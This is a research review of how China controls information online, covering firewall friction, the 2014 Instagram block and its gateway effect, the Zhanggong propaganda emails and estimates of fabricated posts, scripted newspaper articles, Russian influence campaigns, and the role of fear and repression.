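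The trouble of getting a VPN explains only part of the difference. Hong Kong was more international, and its residents had their own politics to discuss. Twitter is also more useful to people whose friends are on it, so a modest barrier can have a large effect over several years as people settle on a domestic alternative. The few mainland users were also unusual. Only 39 percent had set their accounts to Chinese and 48 percent to English, which suggests that many were foreigners or had lived abroad.

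A third piece of evidence comes from censors' working hours. Chinese social media companies have fewer moderators working at weekends, so sensitive posts made on a Friday tend to stay up longer than those made on other days. In the dissertation that preceded the book, Roberts studied online discussion after 120 self-immolations between 2011 and 2013, most of them protests in Tibet, and found that discussion lasted longer when the event fell on a weekend.

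The comparison between weekends and weekdays is better evidence of cause than the survey or the comparison with Hong Kong, because the day of the week changes how quickly posts disappear but probably has little to do with how important an event is. However, people also have more free time at weekends, which could prolong a discussion even if the censors worked as usual. The weekend comparison also measures how long people keep talking about a subject, so it doesn't show whether anyone who missed the posts would have acted on them.

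### The day China blocked Instagram

On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram, reportedly because it worried that pictures of police using tear gas would reach the mainland. Because the block was sudden and affected an app that people mostly used for entertainment, Hobbs and Roberts could compare behaviour just before and just after access became much harder.

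In a sample of 419,279 public Instagram posts with location tags from mainland China in September and October, an average of 6,368 people posted each day before Instagram was blocked. Afterwards, 3,376 did, or 53 percent as many. Nearly half of the active users gave up an app they liked because they now needed a VPN to reach it, while the rest got a VPN or already had one.

The people who stayed on Instagram had received more likes and comments before the block, which fits the idea that those with more to lose will go to more trouble. VPN Express rose from the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on 28 September to the sixth a day later. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 million and 16 million people crossed the firewall to keep using Instagram. These totals are rough because they depend on guesses about how many users post on a given day and how many of them tag their location.

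Twitter and Instagram were now behind the same firewall, and the same VPN opened both. Hardly anyone on the mainland used Twitter, which had been blocked for five years, but about half of Instagram's active users stayed because they were used to it and would have lost friends and pictures by leaving. The effect of friction depends on what people already use, and a barrier that keeps almost everyone away from an unfamiliar service may stop only half of those who already depend on it.

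People who got a VPN to reach Instagram could also use it to reach other blocked sites. New Twitter accounts from China rose more than 600 percent on the day of the block. The number of active users in Hong Kong did not jump, so it is unlikely that the protests themselves caused the rise. Most of the newcomers had little interest in politics. Almost 80 percent of the accounts they first followed belonged to entertainers, artists or athletes, and 1 percent of their first ten posts mentioned Hong Kong politics, compared with 3 percent of posts by established users. By their second day, the newcomers mentioned the subject about as often as everyone else.

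Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something makes more people want to see it. Instagram lost users in China after the block, so censorship did not make Instagram itself more attractive. People made the effort to get around the block so they could keep using Instagram, and this incidentally gave them access to everything else the firewall blocked.

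At the time, China blocked only certain political pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Those pages received about 160,000 more views on the day of the block than in the preceding week. Readers looked up the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989 and the careers of Chinese leaders as well as the events in Hong Kong. This suggests that many of them were new to VPNs, because long-time users could have read those pages earlier. The figures cover readers worldwide, though, so some of the increase may have come from outside China.

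The rise in political reading is more consistent with the Beijing experiment, in which free access had almost no effect, than it first appears. Even if every additional Wikipedia view came from a different person who had crossed the firewall for Instagram, those readers would be only 1 to 2 percent of the 8 million to 16 million who crossed. In Beijing, at most about 2 percent of the students with free access alone read foreign news regularly. One day of Wikipedia views is a much weaker measure than 18 months of browsing records, but both suggest that a small share of people with new access look for political information, which in China can still be a great many people.

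Some of the effect lasted. The dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, and Hobbs and Roberts checked when the Chinese-language Twitter users who discussed his death had opened their accounts. About three times as many had joined in the week after the Instagram block as in an average week of the preceding two months. Total sign-ups that week had been about six times the average, so the newcomers were less political as a group, and each was roughly half as likely to discuss Liu as someone who had joined in an ordinary week.

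### When friction fails

Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, when the blocked service has no good substitute and when people run little risk of punishment for getting around it. The 2014 block of Instagram met all three conditions. The third may no longer hold in China, given the 2026 notices threatening students over VPN use. Fear of punishment might now keep many people from getting around a similar block the way Instagram's users did.

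A crisis can have a similar effect without any new block. Roberts cites survey evidence that many more people used VPNs in the days after the 2015 chemical warehouse explosion in Tianjin. Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center, in its account of her 2020 talk, also reports a jump in VPN downloads at that time. In the model's terms, the explosion made news more valuable to people but no harder to reach. The Instagram block made it harder to reach something that people already valued highly. In both cases, people who got a VPN for one purpose could also use it for others.

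A government can respond to people evading censorship by making VPNs harder to use. From November 2014, people in China reported increasing trouble with VPNs, and in January 2015 Beijing reportedly upgraded the firewall. Hobbs and Roberts think this could have been a reaction to the growing number of people evading censorship, but they cannot establish the motive. Such a crackdown would drive out people with only a mild interest in staying, leaving a smaller and more determined group. It is unclear whether that group would be better or worse at organising.

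For a government, the benefits of a sudden block can still outweigh these drawbacks. If the most urgent danger was that pictures from Hong Kong would inspire protests elsewhere, halving Instagram's active users for a few critical weeks may have mattered more than a long-term increase in VPN use.

### Slowing a service down

China dealt with Google more gradually. In January 2010, Google announced it had suffered a cyberattack from China and threatened to stop filtering its search results there. In March it began sending mainland users to its unfiltered Hong Kong site. The government blocked that site and throttled other Google services, so only about a quarter of requests to Gmail and the social network Google Plus succeeded. According to Roberts's dissertation, Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013.

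Roberts interviewed young people during fieldwork in China in the summer of 2010. Most of those who had used Gmail had already moved to Chinese email providers, and many did not know that the government had caused the delays. None of the students she talked to had downloaded a VPN to keep using Google. A minority knew about the throttling and kept using Google anyway, as a small act of defiance.

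Hobbs and Roberts suggest that the slow approach may have been a way to wean people off Google without giving them a sudden reason to get around the firewall. People could move gradually to Chinese email and search services that worked, without cutting off conversations overnight. By the time the government fully blocked Google in 2014, relatively few people still used it regularly.

This is a plausible reading, but the fall in Google's market share is weak evidence for it. Some observers thought Google was already losing to its Chinese competitor Baidu before the dispute. One of China's largest telecommunications companies also dropped Google search from its platform, which had nothing to do with slow connections. The dissertation cites research by Google in which a delay of 0.4 seconds reduced searches by only 0.44 percent. Delays that short could not have caused such a collapse, although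 a service that fails three times out of four is a far greater nuisance.

### Other countries and other barriers

The two strongest studies cover China before 2018, where the domestic internet was large enough to offer a substitute for almost everything. Hobbs and Roberts think sudden blocks in Turkey, Iran and Egypt may also have pushed people towards VPNs, but their data cover only China.

Their conditions help distinguish between other governments' methods. Russia has slowed YouTube and foreign messaging apps while promoting Max, a state-backed messenger. If the account of Google's decline is right, this should provoke less evasion than an overnight block, as long as people find Max an acceptable replacement. People need their contacts to be on the same messenger, so a government has a strong incentive to move whole schools, workplaces and families at once. The same need hindered the family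 in China that tried to use Signal.

Uganda literally taxed access to information by charging people to use social media. Such a charge falls most heavily on the poor, as Roberts says the firewall does, but it is much harder to deny than a slow connection because everyone who pays knows who imposed it. A VPN that hides which sites a person visits may also avoid the charge, so the policy gives people a reason to get a tool that also opens blocked sites.

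Iran has allowed some groups more open internet access than others. This could weaken resistance to blocking, because the professionals and businesses that most need foreign sites would no longer have to campaign for everyone's access or help sustain the market for VPNs. It would also make the divide between well-informed people and the wider public depend on official permission, whereas in China it depends on how much trouble people are willing to take to get around the firewall.

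More access to foreign media does not always hurt a ruler. East Germans could buy aerials to watch West German television, and Chen and Yang cite research by Kern and Hainmueller which found that watching it made people more supportive of the East German government. In Beijing, students who read *The New York Times* became more critical of the Chinese government. The quizzes had steered them to political reporting on China, while East Germans could also watch West German television for entertainment.

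## Flooding and distraction by governments

In a crisis, people will go to a lot of trouble to get news, so barriers that normally deter them stop working. A government can still try to fill the conversation with other topics. There is strong evidence that the Chinese government does this on a very large scale. The evidence that it works is much weaker, and the best measurements of how such campaigns affect people come from Russian operations aimed at foreigners.

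### The Zhanggong emails

In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, an urban district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. The office ran a local branch of the Fifty Cent Party, the government workers who post under false names. These workers emailed the office copies of their posts to claim credit for finishing their assignments.

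Journalists found a few striking examples, but nobody had systematically analysed the archive, which was a jumble of screenshots, spreadsheets and attachments. For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts from 1,208 of the emails. More than 200 government offices had written 99.3 percent of the posts. The propaganda office itself wrote about a fifth, and others came from the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. The researchers found no sign that anyone earned fifty cents a post, or any other fee, and they think the work was probably part of the officials' ordinary jobs. They also looked for automated accounts and concluded that people had written the posts.

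Until then, most journalists and scholars had believed that these commentators argued with the government's critics. Chinese internet users believed it too. King and colleagues collected 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the Fifty Cent Party, and 65 percent of these posts were arguments about controversial issues or taunts aimed at foreign countries. The researchers found neither in a random sample of 200 leaked posts.

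Most of the real posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and thanks to revolutionary heroes. One reads "I love China". The researchers estimated that cheerleading made up about 80 percent of the archive, using a statistical method for measuring the mix of categories in a large body of text. Another 14 percent was praise or suggestions that hardly anyone would dispute, such as gratitude for better housing.

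Commentators might have sent their superiors only their most wholesome work. To check this, the researchers downloaded what the 498 accounts named in the emails had posted on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They then searched Zhanggong and 100 randomly chosen counties for similar accounts that the emails did not mention.

| Posts | Cheerleading | Arguing or taunting |
|---|---|---|
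| By people accused of being commentators | 5% | 65% |
| In the leaked emails | about 80% | almost none |
| From Weibo accounts named in the emails | 51% | 6% |
| From similar accounts elsewhere in Zhanggong | 57% | 4% |
| From similar accounts in 100 counties | 64% | 8% |

The drop from 80 to 51 percent suggests that the emails somewhat overstated the share of cheerleading, though some officials also used these accounts to post their own opinions. Argument was rare in every sample.

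The researchers suspected an unnamed account if it had commented on or forwarded a post by the local government and had no more than ten followers. A genuine supporter with few followers could also meet both conditions, so the researchers sent private messages to a sample of account holders. Posing as ordinary users, they praised a comment and asked whether the person had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of those who answered, 59 percent of the suspected commentators said yes, as did 57 percent of the known commentators from Zhanggong, but only 19 percent of a random sample of other users.

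This is good evidence that most of the suspects were genuine commentators. However, only 6.5 percent of people replied, and the researchers kept the sample size secret to protect them, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error.

The Chinese government provided a less deliberate check on the study's findings. When a draft made international news in 2016, the state-owned *Global Times* published an editorial, only in Chinese, that defended public opinion guidance as necessary. It implied that the researchers had confused official commentators with unauthorised groups, but it did not challenge their conclusions. King and colleagues treat this as tacit confirmation, but a newspaper's failure to dispute the findings is weak evidence for them.

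### Riots, festivals and Party meetings

The commentators posted in bursts. King and colleagues describe eight large ones, which together account for about 35,000 posts, or four fifths of the archive. By far the largest came in April 2013, around Qingming, the festival when families sweep their ancestors' graves. The commentators wrote more than 18,000 posts about heroes who had died for China. Qingming has a history of protest, and it can draw attention to the people killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Other bursts coincided with political meetings and a new holiday for martyrs.

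Two bursts of posts followed violence in Xinjiang. The first came after riots in Shanshan in the summer of 2013. At 5:30 one afternoon, the Zhanggong authorities circulated an email that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang and identified the events as terrorism. At 8:00 that evening, they reported to the city government that they had created hundreds of posts about subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping. Another 3,500 posts, on topics such as good governance, followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi in the spring of 2014.

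These two bursts are the best evidence of deliberate distraction, because the posts had little to do with the events and no festival explains their timing. They make up only about a tenth of the archive. The Qingming posts are harder to interpret, since officials might well praise dead heroes on a day for honouring the dead even if nobody feared a protest. The emails include instructions to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events", but they rarely give the reason for a particular burst.

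The timing of new accounts also suggests direction from the central leadership. Commentators in Zhanggong opened an average of 7.7 accounts a month, but they opened 156 in February 2014, when Xi told officials to improve their guidance of online opinion. Openings of suspected accounts that the emails did not mention surged similarly one to two months later.

### From one district to 448 million posts

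King and colleagues' national estimate starts from this single district and scales up in four steps.

1. The archive contains 30,215 posts from the year beginning on 11 February 2013. The emails name 202 Weibo accounts that seem to have existed only for government posts, and the researchers found 829 more like them. They assumed that the archive had missed other posts in the same proportion, and multiplied 30,215 by 1,031/202 to get 154,216 posts.
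2. They assumed that 62 percent of the district's residents used the internet, which was the national rate for urban areas. That makes 0.531 government posts per internet user.
3. They applied this rate to Jiangxi province. National rates of internet use for urban and rural areas imply about 20.05 million users there, and therefore 10.65 million posts.
4. They divided the 10.65 million posts by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi to get 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying this by China's 617.58 million internet users gives 448 million posts.

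The last two steps use different numbers for users in Jiangxi. If both use the same number, it cancels out, and the national total is 0.531 times 617.58 million, or about 328 million. The published figure could still be right if internet use in Zhanggong was also well below the national urban rate, at about 45 percent rather than 62 percent.

Other assumptions matter at least as much. If half of the 829 additional accounts belonged to ordinary people, the total would fall by about 40 percent. Zhanggong may also have been unusually active because it has a revolutionary history to celebrate. On the other hand, the method may miss posts by organisations such as the Communist Youth League. King and colleagues give no margin of error, but they set out their assumptions so that others can change them. Their estimate is good evidence that the government wrote hundreds of millions of posts a year,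 but poor evidence of exactly how many. The finding about cheerleading is more secure because it rests on samples from 100 counties.

The 448 million posts are a small share of Chinese social media. More than half appeared on government websites. The other 212 million were among about 80 billion posts a year on commercial sites, or about 1 in 377. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen posts a day on those sites would see a fabricated one roughly every four days. King and colleagues put the share on commercial sites at 1 in 178, but they counted all 448 million posts.

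Timing could make a large difference. If a tenth of the year's 212 million posts appeared on one day, they would make up nearly one in ten of that day's posts. This example is hypothetical, because the archive does not show how closely districts coordinated their bursts.

### How dull posts might distract people

In the earlier model of a reader's choice, flooding raised *a*, the value of the best available distraction. Slogans about martyrs probably do little to raise *a*, since few people would choose to spend fifteen minutes reading them. They could instead raise *k*, the time it takes readers to find what they are looking for.

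Suppose the government writes a share *f* of the posts in a discussion and readers cannot filter them out. A reader then has to look through 1/(1 − *f*) times as many posts to see the same number of genuine ones. If *f* is 10 percent, the search takes 11 percent longer. At 50 percent it takes twice as long, and at 90 percent ten times as long. On an ordinary day in the model, raising the time required from six minutes to seven was enough to prevent a protest. If readers spent all six minutes scrolling, government posts would have that effect at about 14 percent of the discussion. This kind of flooding depends more on volume than quality, which is one reason to expect AI-written posts to matter.

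King and colleagues offer a different explanation for why the commentators avoid arguments. Replying to a critic keeps people discussing the topic, while changing the subject may end the discussion. Arguing back would also distort the balance of praise and criticism online, which the central government uses to monitor local officials.

Officials may instead write cheerful posts because it is easy and safe, and because they have to show their superiors that they have done something. This would fit the emails in which they claim credit, and the large share of posts on government websites, where few potential protesters may see them. King and colleagues respond that the bursts are too well coordinated, and too often close to sensitive events, to be routine. Both explanations may be partly right. Routine could account for much of the output on holidays, but it does not easily explain why officials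 produced hundreds of posts within hours of learning about a riot.

### The same article in many newspapers

The Chinese government also floods the press, and openly published articles leave better evidence than secret commentators do. For *Censored*, Roberts collected articles from newspapers' websites and measured how similar their texts were. Similarity alone would not prove much, because newspapers everywhere print the same agency reports. She then compared the near-identical articles with leaked propaganda directives, which showed that the government had ordered newspapers to print some of these articles.

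Roberts and three colleagues later applied this approach to a decade of news in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). They studied what they call scripted propaganda, meaning articles that the government writes and many newspapers must print. According to *Speaking with One Voice*, a summary of the study by SCCEI at Stanford, they looked for similar articles that at least 10 of 46 newspapers had published on the same day, and checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked directives. Weather reports and football results, which newspapers often share voluntarily, rarely appeared in such large groups. The researchers still have to infer an order when no directive has leaked.

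Scripted articles rose from 6.1 percent of the content of Communist Party newspapers in 2012 to 7.8 percent in 2022. On their front pages, the share rose from 6.7 percent in 2012 to 20.3 percent in 2021. The summary gives two different sets of annual figures for commercial newspapers, a rise from 2 to 4 percent and a rise from 4 to 6 percent. During major political meetings, scripts made up more than half of all articles in Party newspapers and over 30 percent in commercial ones. Newspapers also changed the wording of the scripts less and less.

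About 10 percent of the headline stories on the homepage of Sina.com, a popular news portal, were scripted too. The scripts covered much more than ideology. Around 40 percent of articles about diplomacy were scripted, as were about 10 percent of articles about crime and crises. One scripted article from May 2012 was a factual report on heavy rain and the response to it.

Forcing newspapers to print certain articles has a more certain effect on the supply of information than posting on social media does. A front page has limited space, so a required article takes the place of one that the editors might have chosen, while a social media site can always hold another post.

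The same system can also limit coverage of a subject. Waight and colleagues examined 1.07 million articles from 708 newspapers at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. SCCEI reports that for most of the first three weeks of January 2020, these newspapers together published fewer than 50 articles a day about the disease, nearly all of them scripted. The number rose to 1,250 on 21 January, two days before the government locked down Wuhan, and then to between 10,000 and 15,000 a day. The government used scripts to delay information about the crisis, without needing to crowd it out with other news.

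### Following an invented story

Russia's Storm-1516 campaign provides better evidence about effects because its stories are specific enough for researchers to trace. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) studied 11 false stories released between July 2023 and December 2024. Each alleged that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought a luxury such as a yacht, a French vineyard or a Bugatti.

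The campaign uses a method known as narrative laundering. Its operators plant a story in an obscure place and pass it through sources that look more and more respectable, until ordinary people repeat it without knowing where it came from. Paid influencers do much of this work. Viginum, a French government agency, examined 77 of the campaign's stories and found no widespread use of automated accounts.

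In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), a podcast in which Jackson interviewed two of the researchers, Linvill explained why the stories were convenient to study. Nobody had been mentioning Cartier alongside Zelenskyy before the campaign claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on its jewellery, and it was hard to discuss the claim without naming Cartier, so the researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned both names. They did the same for Google searches, and compared each week after a story's release with the four weeks before the release.

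| Average across the 11 stories | Before release | Week of release | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of X posts about the couple that mentioned the story | under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 points | no clear change |
| Share of X posts about the couple that alleged corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 points | no clear change | no clear change |
| Searches for the story relative to searches for Zelenskyy | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 points | +0.8 points |

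The searches suggest that real people noticed the stories, whereas paid accounts could have produced all the posts. But the searches do not show that people believed the stories, because someone who doubted that Zelenskyy had bought a Bugatti might also have looked it up.

The second row of the table shows that the overall share of posts alleging corruption rose from about 10 to 17 percent. The share would have stayed the same if people who already talked about corruption had merely found a new example. The researchers had an AI model, GPT-4o mini, classify 40,000 randomly chosen posts. It agreed with human coders on 73 percent of a test sample and caught only 58 percent of the posts that they considered allegations of corruption. It therefore probably understated how common such allegations were, although the rise could still be accurate if the model made similar mistakes every week.

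Each story's effect was brief, but the campaign made up for this by releasing more stories. Warren and colleagues calculate that over all 78 weeks, the 11 stories made corruption allegations about 10 percent more common, or about one extra allegation for every hundred posts about the couple. News organisations debunked nearly every story, often quickly, but posts supporting the allegations outnumbered posts fact-checking them by more than 27 to 1.

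The first result is convincing because it is hard to think of anything but the campaign that could have made people connect Zelenskyy with a Bugatti. The average may be too high, though, because researchers can study only the stories that somebody noticed and traced to Storm-1516, which leaves out any that failed to attract attention. Warren and colleagues also suggest that the whole campaign may have influenced 7 to 10 percent of the discussion of its targets, but that assumes its other stories had as much effect as these 11.

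A more important limit of the study as evidence about distraction is that the invented story took up little of the discussion. In the week of a release, about eight in 100 posts about the couple mentioned it. This is enough to introduce a subject, but far too little to crowd out the others. The study also measured the story's share of posts, which can rise without any loss of other discussion. X users wrote an average of 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so adding about 6,200 about a yacht would give the yacht 7.6 percent of the total even if every other post still appeared.

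Storm-1516 has continued since the study period. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes its attempt to undermine international trust in those countries' ability to defend themselves and support Ukraine. It notes that the operation has been publicly linked to Russian military intelligence.

### Attention without persuasion

An earlier Russian campaign had no detectable effect on opinions. During the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, posed as Americans on Twitter. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, found this by combining repeated surveys of 1,496 American users with records of the posts in their feeds. They also looked for campaigns by China, Iran and Venezuela, but Russian posts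 accounted for 86 percent of users' exposure to state campaigns.

The campaign's reach was large but very uneven. Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of its posts, but 1 percent of survey respondents received 70 percent of the exposure. People who called themselves strong Republicans, who needed the least persuasion to vote for Donald Trump, saw about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, respondents had an average of 4 Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

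The researchers checked whether people with more of these posts in their feeds changed their minds more than others. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and views on eight political issues, how far apart people thought the candidates were, or voting. For all but one of 18 measures of opinion, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Their estimate for voting was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a range from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

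The study makes it unlikely that the campaign had a large effect on its readers' opinions, but does not prove that it had none. The study did not randomize who saw the posts, it covered only Twitter, and its estimates depend heavily on the few people who saw most of the material.

The two results are compatible because Warren and colleagues measured what people talked about, while Eady and colleagues measured what they thought. Warren and colleagues also argue that studies like Eady's may miss indirect effects. If a story spreads widely, someone who never sees the original post may still hear it from a friend, so comparing people who did and did not see the post will understate its influence. Eady and colleagues did count retweets, the main way Russian posts reached people, but not stories that others retold in their own words.

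That argument explains how an effect on opinion could have escaped notice, but it is not evidence that there was one. Warren and colleagues did not measure attitudes. They suggest that a campaign can succeed without changing any minds if politicians mistake a noisy conversation for the views of their supporters. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a member of Congress, linked to the yacht story while arguing against aid to Ukraine. This shows how such a story can enter a political debate, but she might have opposed the aid anyway, so it is not evidence that the story changed the outcome.

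### Audiences at home

Both Russian campaigns targeted foreigners, who could also get news from sources that the Russian government did not control. A government that floods its own country can fill newspapers and social media at the same time, delete competing posts, and continue for decades. Eady and colleagues think that the Russian posts had little influence partly because domestic news greatly outnumbered them. That reason would not apply in a country where the government writes much of the domestic news.

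People who live with propaganda also have more practice at recognising it. "Fifty Cent Party" is a common insult on the Chinese internet. King and colleagues analysed reactions to the *Global Times* editorial and found that 82 percent of the comments on the newspaper's own website that took a position supported public opinion guidance. Only 30 percent of those on Weibo did, and 63 percent were critical. People who comment on such an editorial are not typical of the public, but many of them did not accept the government's justification for guiding their opinions.

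Suspicion of paid commentators may itself help the government. Users often accuse the wrong people of being paid commentators, including a comedian, a lawyer and a blogger known for criticising the government. Someone who suspects that strangers online are working for the state has less reason to trust them when they propose a meeting, even if the suspicion is wrong. King and colleagues did not test this, and a government that depends on secrecy might not want people to be so aware of its commentators.

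King and colleagues state that they could not measure how much cheerleading posts distract people in China from a protest or scandal. They cite psychological research in which distraction reduced anger more than dwelling on its cause did. But a person in an experiment has to pay attention to the distraction, while someone on Weibo can scroll past it.

The effect would be difficult to measure from the leaked emails alone. Chinese censors delete posts about events that could bring people together, and such events also set off some of the bursts of commentators' posts. If people soon stopped talking about the Shanshan riots, the cause could have been the deletions, the cheerleading or other news. A convincing test would need to compare similar places or days with equally fast deletion but different numbers of commentators' posts.

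SCCEI notes that in January 2020, searches on the Chinese search engine Baidu showed public interest in COVID-19 rising while independent reporting lagged behind. The government's tight control of newspapers had limited what people could read about the outbreak, but had not stopped them from searching for information about it.

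## How much control still rests on fear

Most of the Beijing students ignored blocked news even when they could reach it for free, and nobody has measured how well cheerful posts distract people in China. If friction and flooding do not fully explain why people in authoritarian states stay quiet, fear of punishment might. But Roberts argued in her dissertation that fear is neither the main nor the most effective way to control information on the Chinese internet.

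Friction and force could be related in at least three ways. Friction may have replaced force because it gets a ruler the same result with less public anger. It may work only when backed by force, in which case it would fail if nobody went to prison. Or governments may rely on friction in quiet times and switch to force when friction fails. Which of these is true matters for power concentration, because running prisons and riot squads takes many willing people, while slowing down a website takes far fewer.

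### After the censors delete a post

In *Censored*, Roberts tests whether deleting a post frightens its writer away from the topic. She compares pairs of similar Weibo users who had written similar posts, only one of which the censors removed. The posts came from Weiboscope, a research project that copies posts as they appear and later checks which have gone. Users whose posts were removed were more likely than their counterparts to keep posting about the same topic and to complain about censorship.

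Researchers later matched 879 Weibo posts from 2012 by a different method and also found that censored users did not post less. But about 25 percent of these users' later posts went missing, compared with 20 percent for the others. The censors may have been watching them more closely, or the users may have become more provocative. Some users may also have grown nervous and deleted their own posts, since the missing posts left only a notice that they did not exist.

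For the dissertation, Roberts compared what 516 bloggers wrote just before and just after losing a post. The share of their writing that was about politics fell by only about 1 percent, and they were no less critical of the government. But she had to leave out people whose entire blogs had vanished, and the sample did not include famous bloggers or people too frightened to start a blog. Fear would probably affect these groups most.

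She also tested readers in the summer of 2013, when she gave 150 students at two Beijing universities five minutes to read from a list of blog posts on four mildly sensitive topics, such as protests against a chemical plant. The students knew that she was recording what they read. For a randomly chosen group, the first post they opened on one topic led to an error page like the ones Chinese sites show in place of deleted posts. About two thirds of respondents thought such a page meant government censorship. Students who saw the error page were more likely to pick another post on the same topic next, and more likely to say afterwards that the government should censor less.

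In this experiment, the next post on the topic was one click away. A curious reader at home might need a VPN, and may not be curious enough to spend fifteen minutes getting access. A more serious limit is that these tests all concern deletion, which usually has no further consequences for an ordinary user. They are good evidence that seeing censorship rarely scares such people, but little evidence of how they would react to a real threat of prison. Roberts told the US commission in 2017 that punishment for speech had become more common under Xi Jinping, though it still fell mainly on prominent people.

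### Fewer killings and fewer prisoners

Guriev and Treisman looked for a similar shift away from fear across the world's dictatorships. Using more than 950 sources, they estimated how many people each authoritarian leader had killed or imprisoned for political reasons, up to 2015. They included leaders who first took power after 1945 and stayed in office at least five years, and grouped them by the decade they took power.

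| Share of authoritarian leaders with | Earlier group | Took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in their peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

The killings include assassinations, shootings of unarmed protesters and all deaths of political prisoners in custody. The fall is even steeper after excluding leaders who faced a civil war or major insurgency, so a decline in civil wars does not explain it. Human rights groups also monitor abuse more closely than they used to, so the older figures probably miss more of it than the recent ones.

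Rulers may have a personal reason to avoid bloodshed. Of the leaders with no recorded political killings, 36 percent went into exile, went to prison or died within a year of leaving office, compared with 86 percent of those with more than 10,000 killings a year. Guriev and Treisman do not claim that the violence caused these outcomes. A ruler with dangerous enemies might kill more people and also be more likely to have one of these outcomes.

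The figures leave out leaders who took power after 2010, including Xi in China and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi in Egypt, because they had not been in power for five years by 2015. Even in the most recent group, about three quarters of leaders faced allegations of torture.

A government can also hold fewer prisoners without people fearing it less. In Granovetter's square of 100 potential rioters, the police could stop the riot by arresting only the person with a threshold of 1. Police who know whom to arrest need to jail few people, and Guriev and Treisman note that new surveillance technology has made it easier to find troublemakers before they act. They add that many rulers now prefer short detentions, house arrest, or the loss of a job, home or place to study, which are easier to pass off as non-political. The Chinese notices of 2026 threatened students who used VPNs with this kind of loss, which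 a count of prisoners would not include.

### What people hide from surveys

Very few of the city dwellers in Roberts's 2015 survey said that fear kept them from crossing the firewall. To find out how much people in China conceal in surveys, researchers questioned about 2,000 people there in June 2020 and about 2,000 more in November. They matched both samples to the census on age, gender, income and province.

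The researchers first asked direct questions and then used a list experiment, in which respondents report how many statements they agree with, as Chen and Yang had done with their students. Half of the respondents saw three harmless statements, and the other half saw the same three plus a sensitive one. If the first half agreed with 1.5 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, about 70 percent must have agreed with the sensitive one.

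| Statement | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people | 90–94% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% |

The difference was just as large for protest. When asked directly in June, 64 percent of respondents said they would not protest against the government. Only 8 percent of these, or about 5 percent of all respondents, gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 percent of all respondents indicated that fear of repression kept them from protesting.

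Other list experiments in China have found less concealment, from none to 14 percentage points, and the students in Chen and Yang's study hid almost nothing about their trust in the central government. The true figure is therefore uncertain. It also seems to vary by country, since an earlier list experiment in Russia found about 80 percent support for Vladimir Putin, only 7 points lower than when people were asked directly.

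These results weaken some of the evidence for the friction theory, because Roberts's survey asked about fear directly, but they do not overturn the theory. In 2015, using a VPN was far less dangerous than joining a protest, so the 40 percent does not necessarily apply to people who stayed behind the firewall. Fear may strongly deter people from protesting but have little effect on what they read.

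### Prison for a few and friction for everyone else

Fear can create friction. Roberts argues in the dissertation that when a threat silences a blogger with a large following, readers have to search harder for the same information and never see the threat itself. The government can therefore make information harder to find for millions of people by frightening a few thousand.

In 2013, the Chinese government ran a campaign to intimidate influential Weibo users. The authorities arrested Charles Xue, a venture capitalist with a large following, and accused him of soliciting prostitutes. An article reproduced by China Digital Times reports that other well-known users left or posted less, and that a study for London's *Telegraph* found a sharp drop in the use of Weibo. Fear may have caused the decline, and the timing fits, but people were also moving to WeChat in those years.

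Ordinary users sometimes had reason to fear punishment too. A rule from the same period allowed up to three years in prison for writing an illegal post that enough people had viewed or shared, and police in Gansu province detained a middle-school pupil over a claim about a death at a karaoke bar. Fu, Chan and Chau (2013) examined 111 million Weibo posts from the first half of 2012, when users had to start registering under their real names. They concluded that the policy might have stopped some people from writing about social and political subjects. This differs from Roberts's result, plausibly because losing a post does a user little harm, while police can more easily punish someone whose name they have.

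Friction also depends on companies obeying the government. Chinese social media firms hire censors because they are required to. A missing post is a small nuisance to a reader, but a firm that refused to take posts down could lose its business.

Friction can also help a government use fear. *Censored* points out that because so few people cross the firewall, the authorities can more easily watch them and single them out for threats. If half the country used VPNs, the police could not question everyone who did.

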